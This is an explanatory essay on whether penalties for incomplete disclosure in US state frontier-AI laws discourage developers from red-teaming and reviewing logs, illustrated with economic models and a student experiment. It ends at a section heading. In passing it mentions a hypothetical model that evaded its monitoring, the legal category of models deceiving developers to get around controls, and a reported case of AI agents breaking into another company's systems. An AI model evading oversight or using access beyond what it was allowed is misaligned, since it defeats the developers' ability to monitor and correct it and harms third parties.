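# Do strict penalties for incomplete disclosure discourage AI developers from investigating their own risks?

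## The worry and the AI laws that give rise to it

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behavior before and after release. Until recently, they decided for themselves what to tell outsiders about the results. Three US states have now passed laws covering the largest of these companies. California passed its law in September 2025, New York finalized its law in March 2026, and Illinois followed a few months later. Each law requires developers to report certain safety incidents to a state office and publish summaries of their risk assessments, and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Rules like these apply to what a company knows, which depends a good deal on what it chooses to investigate.

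Suppose a developer has a year of old test logs that almost nobody has read. An engineer has just found one in which a model evaded its monitoring, and she wants to search the rest for similar episodes. The company's lawyer is uneasy because the company would have to report anything serious fully and within days, and the state could also fine it if the report later proved incomplete. If nobody searches, the company has nothing to report and so can't file an incomplete report. The engineer replies that the model may do it again with worse results, and that she would rather find out from the logs. Whether the company searches, and how much the fine for an incomplete report affects that decision, are partly empirical questions, but people debating AI policy have so far answered them mostly by argument.

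The engineer proposes an incident review, which is an investigation of what went wrong in a particular event, or a search of past records for such events. In internal red-teaming, the more familiar activity, a developer's own staff deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. Both leave written records of problems. A candor rule is a legal duty to give a regulator or the public truthful and sufficiently complete information about safety, and the candor penalty is the sanction for a disclosure that is false, misleading or incomplete. Many candor rules contain a knowledge trigger, which means that the duty to report begins only once the company knows, or has assessed, something. A legislature can also impose a duty to look, which requires the company to test, monitor or investigate whether or not it suspects a problem. Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when fear of legal consequences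 reduces lawful and useful activity, in this case red-teaming and incident review.

Legislators penalize incomplete disclosure to stop AI companies from hiding the risks they find. The worry is that these penalties also make it more attractive for companies to avoid looking for risks, because a disclosure rule that covers only what a company knows doesn't apply to risks it hasn't discovered.

### What can deter a developer from looking

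The candor penalty is only one of the concerns the lawyer might have, and perhaps not the biggest. It applies when a company says something wrong or leaves out something it had to include, so the more a company finds, the more it has to disclose and the greater its exposure to the penalty.

Separately from any disclosure penalty, if a model injures somebody, the victims or the state may pursue the developer for the injury, whatever it disclosed. Finding and fixing a fault reduces the number of victims, but a developer that finds a fault and ships the model anyway, or takes six months to fix it, looks reckless rather than unlucky. In a September 2026 explainer on US disclosure law, CNA describes how the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and cyber statutes against the maker of an autonomous system. Prosecutors would argue that the company "recklessly or knowingly" allowed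 the misconduct. It is harder to argue that a company knew about a problem if it never tested for it.

Findings can also be used as evidence in court. A red-team report is a dated document in which the company's own experts describe how the product does something dangerous, which makes it very useful to an opposing lawyer. Evidence is used to prove what a company owes, so it is distinct from the liability itself, though people often confuse the two. Even if a state waived all its own fines for violations that companies report, a private plaintiff could still show the report to a jury. Regulators can use such documents as well. According to CNA, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, could act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known weaknesses. The company's own test records would be the natural proof that it knew about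 them.

Disclosing a risk can bring bad publicity even without a law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information come under more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They wrote this in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

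These fears need different remedies. Halving the fine for an incomplete report would not prevent bad press. A self-disclosure credit reduces or removes the state's sanction for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation, but it does not affect private lawsuits. A safe harbor protects conduct that meets stated conditions, but only from the legal consequence it specifies, so lawmakers have to choose which consequence to cover. Under non-punitive reporting, the regulator promises not to punish the person or company that makes a qualifying report, but that promise does not bind anyone else. Evidence about one fear is also a poor guide to the others. If companies audit themselves more once a state makes audit reports inadmissible, then fear of courtroom evidence was holding them back, but it remains open whether penalties for incomplete disclosure discourage companies from investigating.

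### The incentive to skip the assessment

Arnold and Llerena state the worry most clearly for AI, and they limit it to laws that require a company to report only in connection with a risk assessment and set no minimum for what the assessment must contain. Under such a law, a company has less to report if it assesses its risks less rigorously, and nothing to report if it skips the assessment, so it gains by doing either. They still favor more mandatory reporting, on models that companies use only internally as well as on released ones, and they think the perverse incentive shrinks once the law contains minimum requirements.

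This reasoning does not depend on the size of the fine. Even if there were no fine for a false report, a truthful one would still bring questions from officials, and a company could avoid those questions by having nothing to report. A candor penalty adds another reason to avoid having findings, because the company could be fined if it doesn't disclose them correctly. A strict penalty would therefore strengthen an existing incentive, by an amount that depends on how often honest companies expect to be fined by mistake. Arnold and Llerena offer no case of a developer that skipped an assessment for this reason. Developers also have their own reasons to test, such as not wanting to sell a product that misbehaves, so this incentive alone does not determine what they will do.

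A dispute over California's law, SB 53, concerned speaking and not testing, but it runs into the same gap. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about the ban on false or misleading statements under a post titled *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. One commenter's complaint was that any remark about catastrophic risk now carries some danger that officials will judge it misleading, so companies have a reason to avoid the topic. The reply came back that the law exempts statements made in good faith, and that bad faith is probably hard to prove in court. Saying nothing is probably safer still, the commenter answered, at least in interviews and blog posts, and the friction gets worse when what company staff would like to say runs against prevailing opinion. (The comparison was with COVID-19.)

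A user called tlevin then argued that this would be a problem if the ban stood alone, but that companies cannot simply say nothing, because SB 53 also makes them publish their framework for assessing catastrophic risk and summaries of their assessments of specific models. The commenter maintained that the incentive persists wherever publication is optional, and tlevin did not deny that it exists. tlevin still considered the penalty for bad-faith falsehoods a net gain, provided that the law forces companies to make sufficiently detailed statements. tlevin thought it probably does, depending on how the state implements it.

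Both seem right within limits. But compulsory publication only makes a company disclose facts it has already gathered. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it conducted under its own framework, and a developer cannot summarize an assessment it did not conduct. In that case, the argument about missing minimums applies and tlevin's answer does not.

### The case for penalties

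Those who want strong penalties point out that developers know far more about their models than any official does. Because disclosure has drawbacks for a company, it will sometimes conceal what it knows if concealment has no consequences. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only weak obligations to share what they know. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, SB 1047, opens with that letter and presents the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations. When California's legislators passed SB 53 a year later, they included a finding that some developers were not reporting consistently or sufficiently on a voluntary basis.

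The letter is testimony from insiders about incentives, which makes it stronger evidence than an outsider's guess but weaker than a count of concealed incidents. It also weakens the case for softening the rules. A company with financial reasons to avoid oversight has them whether the penalty for incomplete disclosure is high or low, and it may decline to investigate its risks for commercial reasons that changing the fine would not affect.

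In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz collected the views of faculty at the University of Virginia's business school. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy, feared that companies would hide vulnerabilities if they expected a report to bring automatic punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker, who studies how information affects company decisions, compared AI incidents to product recalls, where a manufacturer often discovers a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Parker said a recall system needs both incentives to disclose and correct defects and credible consequences for firms that fail to act.

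Laseter worries about penalties for the event a company reports, which differ from penalties for a dishonest report, though the two are often mentioned together. A regulator can treat the event leniently while punishing lies about it severely, and Parker's recall model allows this. If lying goes unpunished, lenience toward the event achieves very little, because officials cannot tell an honest "we found nothing" from a false one. Even then, a company that finds a fault and fixes it without telling anyone has made its model safer, though other developers with the same fault will not learn of it.

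### When the duty to report begins

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their wording. A "frontier model" is one whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such models that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In California, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed SB 315, gives the same date for Illinois, with most of the duties following by 2028. This leaves California's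 law as the only one of the three in force during 2026.

All three laws require reports of a "critical safety incident" and define the term the same way. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Finally, it covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

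Most of what an engineer could find in old logs would therefore not be reportable. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is reportable only if it fits the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena think it far from clear that even the Hugging Face breach does. They object that officials and developers often need the information a report is supposed to provide before they can tell whether an incident involved deception or pointed to a larger danger.

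The carve-out for evaluations matters a lot for the question at hand, and it treats red-teaming and incident review differently. If a red team builds a test to make a model deceive its developer, and the model obliges, that result is not a critical safety incident. If a reviewer finds the same behavior in the logs of ordinary internal use, or in a test of something else, it may be one. As far as incident reports go, these laws put little new cost on deliberate attempts to provoke deception, and the exposure falls on the person reading old records. (Red-team results can still reach the public by another route, since a large developer must summarize the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model.)

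California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a word that SB 53 does not define. The amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) starts a 72-hour clock when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief wording alone, also with 72 hours. (Under all three, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must go to a suitable authority within 24 hours.)

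The difference in wording affects when the reporting period starts. Under a bare "discovering" standard, a company might hold the facts for weeks while a committee declines to decide what they amount to. New York and Illinois prevent this by starting the period when the developer learns the facts. But a developer in either state can still delay the start by not reading its logs, because it has then learned no facts. If it reads them a year later, the period starts then, even though the incident may be very old.

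### Whether the developer has to look

The three statutes require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, when it uses outside evaluators, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of its models. The developer must then comply with it. None of the statutes requires a particular test or a search of past records. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" these matters, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's wording may force more specific promises.

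This amounts to a duty to look, but the developer decides how much looking is required. If its framework promises a monthly log review, skipping the review breaks the law, but if the framework discusses monitoring only in general terms, the engineer's search is optional. More precise promises carry more legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague ones. A developer may also lower its commitments later, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

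The provision closest to Arnold and Llerena's worry requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Each assessment a developer carries out therefore adds to what it must summarize, and a developer that carried out none meets this duty by sending nothing. The framework requirement partly addresses this, since the developer must describe how it assesses internal-use risk and then do what it described. But the law does not specify how often the developer must assess that risk or how much effort it must make.

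Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones. The auditor describes material deviations from the framework and transparency requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor who finds that a promised assessment is missing will have to report it. But the audit measures compliance, so a developer that faithfully follows a thin framework should pass. New York instead gave its new AI office the power to make rules, including rules for further reporting after an incident. The office could use that power to demand more information, though the examples in the statute concern reporting and publication, not compulsory testing.

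### What the fines attach to

| Law | What starts the duty to report an incident | Duty to look | Maximum fine for a misleading statement, a missing incident report or a non-compliant document | Fine for not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | "Discovering" the incident; 15 days to report | What the developer's own framework promises | $1 million per violation | None, unless the developer broke its framework; then $1 million |
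| New York, RAISE Act as amended (2026) | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief; 72 hours | What the framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None, unless the developer broke its framework; then the same limits |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Facts supporting a reasonable belief; 72 hours | What the framework promises, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None, unless the developer broke its framework or skipped the audit; then the same limits |

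The table compares only the three state laws. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to begin receiving safety information under the EU AI Act before most American authorities do. As of mid-September 2026, CNA found no general federal duty to disclose alarming model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, although a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add incident reporting and independent audits.

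On paper, a developer can face a seven-figure fine for concealing something and none for not knowing it. But $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these penalties can reach, and $3 million is 0.6%. (The penalty clauses cover only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under these provisions for failing to do so.) Suppose the lawyer in the opening example sees a one-in-ten chance that an honest report will one day draw the maximum fine. The expected cost in California is then $100,000, which seems unlikely to decide whether such a company searches its logs. The statutes do not specify how to count violations, so a nervous lawyer could reach a larger number by assuming that thirty badly reported incidents might mean thirty fines.

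Legislators had considered much higher penalties. Amendments to California's SB 53 lowered the maximum from $10 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and added the good-faith exception, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original text allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as JD Supra reported when the state was already planning to cut both. It also prohibited knowing "omissions" in the documents that developers produce, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The amended text drops that word and, like the other two laws, bans statements that are materially "false or misleading".

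A developer can get into trouble for leaving things out, because an omission can make a statement misleading and a published document that lacks a required summary does not comply. But an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report. It would be hard to leave enough out of an incident report to be punished for it, so a developer afraid of fines for incompleteness has less to fear from these laws than the term "full disclosure" might suggest.

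All three states have the same good-faith exception. The ban on false or misleading statements does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement may mildly encourage developers to investigate. If a company announces that its model has never evaded monitoring but has not checked the logs, a court could find the claim unreasonable even if the company was sincere. The company can also avoid the problem by announcing nothing, which is the LessWrong commenter's worry. The exception does not cover a failure to report an incident or a breach of the framework.

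These caps mostly don't limit the other deterrents. Each state exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which somewhat reduces the risk of bad publicity. But none of the three statutes gives the findings a safe harbor from other law, and all leave existing rights and remedies in place, so an injured person can sue on the same grounds as before. New York's office must consider passing the reports to the attorney general. In Illinois, the developer sends its report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the fines.

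California and Illinois also protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for giving the attorney general evidence of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. These rules make it riskier to find a problem and hide it, which gives a company inclined to hide problems another reason not to look for them. But the same employees can report a company that skips a search its framework promised.

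## What economic models and laboratory experiments predict

The lawyer who advises against searching the old logs is making a rough calculation of costs. Economists have modeled such calculations since the early 1990s, mostly for polluting factories, risky products and dishonest employees. Their models treat a company as a single decision-maker that works out the expected cost of each option (each possible cost multiplied by its probability) and chooses the cheapest. Real companies are messier, but to build a model, economists have to state what must be true for a harsher penalty to stop a company from looking.

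### When a larger penalty ends the search

Suppose a developer can review its logs for $200,000. The review has a 20% chance of revealing a hazard, which would cost $2 million to fix. An undetected hazard has a 30% chance of surfacing anyway, which would cost the developer $20 million in damages and lost business. These numbers are invented.

Not looking has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.3 × 20, or $1.2 million. If disclosure is free, looking costs 0.2 for the review plus 0.2 × 2 for the possible fix, or $0.6 million in total. The developer looks, and no law has to make it do so. (It could also find the hazard and leave it alone, but that costs at least $1.4 million, so it never pays.)

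Now suppose that disclosing a hazard costs the developer $5 million in bad press, official questions and lawsuits. Looking and disclosing then costs $1.6 million on average, which is more than not looking. But the developer can also fix the hazard without disclosing it. If the penalty for concealment is $10 million and the state catches one concealment in ten, this option costs $0.8 million on average and is the cheapest. The developer then removes the hazard, but people outside the company hear of it only if the state catches the concealment.

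Legislators who dislike the secrecy might raise the penalty to $100 million. The quiet fix would then cost the developer $2.6 million, while honest disclosure would still cost $1.6 million and skipping the review would still cost $1.2 million. The developer would therefore skip the review. It would have no findings to conceal, but the public would face a 6% chance of an accident that the quiet fix would have prevented.

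| Situation (expected costs in $ millions) | Do not look | Look, fix, disclose | Look, fix, conceal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure free, penalty 10 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Disclose |
| Disclosure costs 5, penalty 10 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Conceal |
| Disclosure costs 5, penalty 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | Do not look |
| Disclosure free, penalty 100, state wrongly punishes 5% of honest reports | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | Do not look |
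| Either of the last two, plus an expected cost of 1.0 for skipping a required review | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | Disclose |

The developer that faces a $5 million disclosure cost switches from the quiet fix to ignorance once the penalty passes $30 million. No penalty would make it report honestly, because ignorance is always cheaper. If disclosure cost less than $3 million, the same $100 million penalty would move the developer from the quiet fix to an honest report, as the penalty's supporters want. So a strict penalty can help or hurt, depending on the cost of disclosure, which comes mostly from journalists, customers and private plaintiffs.

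Mistaken penalties can also deter a developer from looking for hazards, even when disclosure is free. If the state wrongly punishes one honest report in twenty at $100 million, each hazard the developer finds carries an extra expected cost of $5 million. Here the candor penalty itself deters the developer, and an error rate of just over 3% would be enough. A duty to look raises the cost of not looking. In the table it adds $1.0 million, though anything above $0.4 million would restore the review.

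A single fine under the state laws is too small to change this developer's decision. At California's maximum of $1 million, a quiet fix costs $0.62 million and a 5% risk of wrongful punishment adds only $10,000 to the cost of looking, so a developer facing the $5 million disclosure cost would still look and keep its findings to itself. (The nervous lawyer who fears thirty separate fines does reach the $30 million at which the developer is ready to give up the review.)

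### What the company already knows

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzed how liability affects a company's decision to learn about a danger. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it gains from finding a danger that is cheap to fix, as the developer does in the first row of the table. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that strict liability is efficient in Shavell's model, meaning that the company investigates when the benefit to society justifies the cost. They attribute this result to the model's assumption that investigating does not make a lawsuit or fine more likely. That assumption is hard to accept for an AI developer whose red-team reports and log reviews could be shown to a jury.

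*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement. Suppose inspectors catch 60% of violators and fine each of them $2.50, so a violator who keeps quiet loses $1.50 on average. If the authority offers a fixed fine of $1.50 to violators who report themselves, they lose no more on average by reporting than by keeping quiet, and violating the law is no more attractive than before. Kaplow and Shavell find that the authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and that those people benefit if they dislike risk, because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

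But the violators in this model know what they have done without having to investigate, so the model fits the episode the engineer has already found in the logs much better than it fits the logs nobody has read. In the worked example, a developer that knows about a hazard has already paid for the review and can no longer choose ignorance. Fixing and disclosing the hazard costs it $7 million, while fixing and concealing it costs $2 million plus a tenth of the penalty, so disclosing is cheaper if the penalty is above $50 million. The $100 million penalty would therefore make this developer report the hazard it knows about, but also cancel the search for others.

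This may be why the two sides in the policy debate misunderstand each other. People who want strict penalties tend to imagine a company that is withholding evidence of a serious risk, and a strict penalty may well make it disclose that evidence. Their opponents imagine a company that has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### When looking creates the evidence

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) studies a company that is criminally liable for its employees' crimes and must decide how closely to monitor them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) develops this analysis and divides the measures a company can take against misconduct into two groups. Preventive measures make misconduct harder or less rewarding, for example by tightening control of cash or by not tying pay to short-run profits. Policing measures, such as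 monitoring, investigating and reporting, make offenders more likely to be caught and punished.

Strict liability works well for prevention, because a company that pays for every offense has good reason to prevent them and knows better than any court which precautions to take. But it can also discourage the company from investigating, because the company will never deter all misconduct, and whatever it uncovers can be used to prosecute the company as well as the employee. Arlen and Kraakman call this the perverse effect of strict liability.

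Suppose that a company's staff commit ten offenses a year and the authorities learn of 20% of them. If the fine is $1 million per offense, the company expects to pay $2 million a year. The company then introduces monitoring, which halves the number of offenses to five but raises the chance that the authorities learn of each one to 60%, so its expected fines rise to $3 million. A fine of $10 million per offense would discourage monitoring even more, because the company would expect to pay $30 million with monitoring and $20 million without it. If monitoring had instead cut the offenses from ten to two, expected fines at the original rate would have fallen to $1.2 million, and a higher fine would have made monitoring more attractive. A higher fine therefore encourages monitoring only if monitoring reduces the number of offenses that the authorities learn about.

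Arlen and Kraakman prefer a "composite" regime, in which penalties are high but the authorities reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report as the law requires. A company that meets all of these duties still pays a substantial penalty, so it still has a reason to prevent offenses. The regime can also help deter employees. They may doubt that management will investigate an offense, because an investigation is expensive and happens after the damage is done, and a threat they don't believe won't deter them. A larger penalty for companies that don't investigate makes the threat believable.

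The weak point is that somebody has to define the duty, which Arlen and Kraakman accept is often difficult and expensive. For that reason, they would leave preventive measures mostly to strict liability. Their setting also differs from an AI developer's. Monitoring employees reduces crime because employees fear being caught, but a search of last year's logs deters nobody, so it makes a model safer only if the developer uses the findings. The drawback they identify still applies, since the search produces evidence against the company, but the benefit depends on how well the developer can repair its model.

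Pfaff and Sanchirico study companies that don't know whether they are obeying the law. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for stray emissions at four sites in Texas, which produced between four and seven million pieces of data. An AI developer with a year of unread logs has a similar problem. In another of their examples, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violations, which Colorado would never have known about otherwise, and the state used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

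In one economic model, a company decides whether to pay for an investigation and then whether to fix what it finds. Investigating always makes the regulator more likely to discover a harm that the company leaves unfixed. Suppose an unknown fault is causing $10 million of harm, and the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering it if the company has investigated but only 25% if it hasn't. If the fine is $20 million, a company that has investigated expects to pay $10 million for leaving the fault alone. That equals the harm, so the company will fix the fault whenever the fix costs less than $10 million.

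The problem arises before the company investigates, when it expects to pay only $5 million if it stays ignorant. If the fix costs $6 million, staying ignorant is cheaper even when the investigation is free, although the fix would prevent $10 million of harm. If the fix costs $12 million, it isn't worth making, and the only effect of investigating is to raise the company's expected fine from $5 million to $10 million. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, public complaints had focused on this extra exposure and missed the other problem, that the company gains too little from a worthwhile fix. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to make a worthwhile fix. This removes the extra exposure when the fix costs $12 million, but the company still stays ignorant when the fix costs $6 million.

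Their solution is to set different fines, which in this example would be $20 million for companies that have investigated and $40 million for companies that haven't. Both kinds of company would then expect to pay $10 million for an unfixed fault, so not investigating would no longer be cheaper.

### Making ignorance expensive

Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge that a regulator usually cannot see how hard a company has looked for problems, and they propose three substitutes. One is how the regulator found the violation. If it found an incriminating internal document, the company had probably been investigating itself, and they argue that the fine should be lower. This reverses what usually happens in court, where such a document is the most damaging evidence the other side can find. In their example, the regulator detects 30% of violations at companies that investigate and finds a revealing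 document in 70% of those cases. At companies that don't investigate, it detects 15% of violations and finds a document in 20% of those cases. If the fine is eight times the harm without a document and one and one-third times the harm with one, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculation works only with one and one-third.)

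Disclosure can also serve as evidence of investigation, because a company that hasn't looked for faults has none to disclose. For the same $10 million fault, the regulator could charge $10 million if the company reports it and $40 million if the regulator discovers it unreported. A company that hasn't investigated expects to pay $10 million. One that has investigated and found the fault would expect to pay $20 million if it kept quiet, so it reports or fixes the fault. Here a large penalty for undisclosed harm encourages investigation, whereas in the worked example such a penalty discouraged it.

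The $40 million fine applies whether or not the company knew about the fault, but the concealment penalty in the worked example applies only to a developer that knew. The same is true of penalties for failing to report an incident under a law that requires developers to report only the incidents they know about. Raising a penalty that developers can avoid by not knowing makes ignorance more attractive, while raising one that applies regardless gives them a reason to investigate.

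Pfaff and Sanchirico take this idea furthest with a scheme they call inverse negligence, which adds a fine when the regulator finds a harm that the company would have fixed had it known. They contrast this with ordinary criminal policy, which punishes a company more severely if it knew about a harm and did nothing. The ordinary policy is why the lawyer in the opening example worries, among other things, about looking reckless.

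These schemes require the regulator to know how investigation changes the chance of detection and, for inverse negligence, how much a fix would have cost. Disclosures also have to be truthful. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might report its minor violations, or even invent a moderate problem, to draw attention away from the serious ones. They also assume that no legal limit prevents the fines the scheme requires. The caps in the state AI laws would keep fines far below the harm from a catastrophe.

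### When bad news costs sales

Disclosure can hurt a company without any fine or lawsuit, because customers leave. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers grow suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company found bad news or never investigated. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that investigates must publish whatever it finds.

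Suppose a company makes a profit of 25 if customers know its product is harmless, 1 if they know it is dangerous, and 9 if they know only that the two are equally likely. (A straight-line demand curve can produce these numbers.) Under mandatory disclosure, a company that investigates its product's risks earns 13 on average and one that doesn't earns 9, so a company would pay up to 4 to investigate.

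If disclosure is instead voluntary and half of all companies have investigated their risks, silence is a bad sign, and a silent company earns only about 5.4. A company that investigates earns 25 if the news is good and 5.4 if it is bad, or 15.2 on average, so investigating is worth 9.8. Mandatory disclosure reduces the value of investigating because a company must publish bad news and because nobody thinks worse of a company that has no findings to publish.

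Polinsky and Shavell conclude that companies learn less about their products' risks under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, but that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything that companies know, while more good news comes out under the voluntary rule because more companies investigate. Polinsky and Shavell say they found no simple way to describe when each rule is better. The two rules are equivalent if companies are strictly liable for harm, because customers who expect full compensation don't care how dangerous a product is.

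This model is some of the best theoretical support for the chilling effect, but the support is weaker than it might appear. In the example, looking is still worth 4 under a disclosure rule that companies cannot evade, so a company will run a test that costs less than that. Looking remains valuable because good news helps a company sell its product. A favorable safety evaluation may well help an AI developer win business customers, but a report that it reviewed last year's logs and found nothing probably wouldn't. The model's case for voluntary disclosure also depends entirely on companies releasing more good news, whereas AI regulators mostly want the bad news.

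Polinsky and Shavell also leave out repairs. In their model, information helps customers decide what to buy and helps the company set a price, but the company has to choose its level of care before it learns anything. For an AI developer, being able to fix a dangerous model is a large part of the reason to test it. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers, so the developer's sales wouldn't reflect the danger to them.

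The model requires that the state can at least sometimes tell whether a company has information it hasn't disclosed. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this, because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, but that a private auditor cannot. They observe that if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should require disclosure, because the requirement could not then discourage investigation. In practice, testing rules are patchy. American regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last.

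### A test with 180 students

Economists can vary penalties in a laboratory in ways a legislature would not. For *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, Murphy and Stranlund (2005) recruited 180 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who each made a production decision on a computer. Students could earn more by accepting a higher chance of an accident, from 5% to 95%. An accident cost them nothing unless an audit uncovered it, in which case they were fined $2.50. The chance of an audit was 60%, so the expected fine for an accident was $1.50.

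Every student played this basic version first and then six others, in which they could report an accident for a reduced fine. In three of these, students learned for free whether they had had an accident. In the other three, they had to pay $0.20 to find out, and they could not report without paying. Students committed to reporting or not before they learned what had happened. They played three practice rounds of each version and then one for real money.

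| Cost of finding out | Fine for a reported accident | Students who committed to report | Expected accidents | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to report | – | – | 91.7 | 108.0 |
| Free | $2.35 | 38 | 82.9 | 95.8 |
| Free | $1.50 | 79 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| Free | $0.97 | 117 | 111.6 | 61.3 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | 66 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| $0.20 | $0.97 | 94 | 98.5 | 72.5 |
| $0.20 | $0.60 | 134 | 118.7 | 51.0 |

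Murphy and Stranlund estimated the expected numbers of accidents and audits for all 180 students from the choices the students made. When finding out was free and the reduced fine equaled the expected fine of $1.50, 79 students committed to report and the number of accidents barely changed, as Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning predicts. The authorities would also have needed about a quarter fewer audits.

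Fewer students committed to report when they had to pay for the information. With a reduced fine of $0.97, 65% committed to report when the information was free and 52% when it cost $0.20. With a reduced fine of $1.50, the share fell from 44% to 37%. Murphy and Stranlund do not test these particular gaps for statistical significance, but both are in the direction the theory predicts, and the charge was small compared with the fines.

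A student who pays to find out whether there was an accident spends that money either way, but benefits from the reduced fine only if there was one. Murphy and Stranlund calculated that the reduced fine therefore had to fall from $1.50 to $0.97 before a student who is indifferent to risk would pay for the information. But a lower fine also makes accidents cheaper. Expected accidents rose from 91.7 in the basic version to 98.5, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), and reached 118.7 with the most generous discount. Part of the increase could reflect practice, since every student played the basic version first. But Murphy and Stranlund rotated the order of the other six versions, and among those, accidents also rose each time the reduced fine fell. A self-disclosure credit can therefore lead to more reports but less care in preventing accidents.

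The students did not behave exactly like the companies in the models. When reporting cost $2.35, more than the expected fine of $1.50 for not reporting, 38 of them still committed to reporting. With the most generous discount, 46 refused to commit. Some people may pay extra to avoid a gamble while others enjoy one, but Murphy and Stranlund did not measure attitudes to risk and are reluctant to attribute the results to them.

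For AI developers, the experiment's omissions matter more than its results. The fine for an unreported accident stayed at $2.50 throughout, so the results cannot show what happens when a legislature raises it. A student who chose not to know faced the same audits and the same fine as one who knew and kept quiet, whereas a developer that never discovers an incident owes no report. Pfaff and Sanchirico worry that finding out makes an audit more likely, but the experiment did not include this effect. Murphy and Stranlund suggest testing it with the same setup. The students also couldn't repair anything, so they could use the information only to report it.

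Students playing for small sums may also behave differently from companies. They earned about $20 on average for an hour and a half, and their accidents hurt nobody. Each student decided alone, but in a company, a manager who may never have seen the logs has to choose between the engineer who wants to search and the lawyer who objects. With millions of dollars at stake, a company might calculate more carefully than the students did, or it might be so frightened by a small chance of a very large fine that it pays little attention to the expected cost. A game with a $2.50 fine can't show which is more likely.

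## Statistical studies of environmental self-auditing

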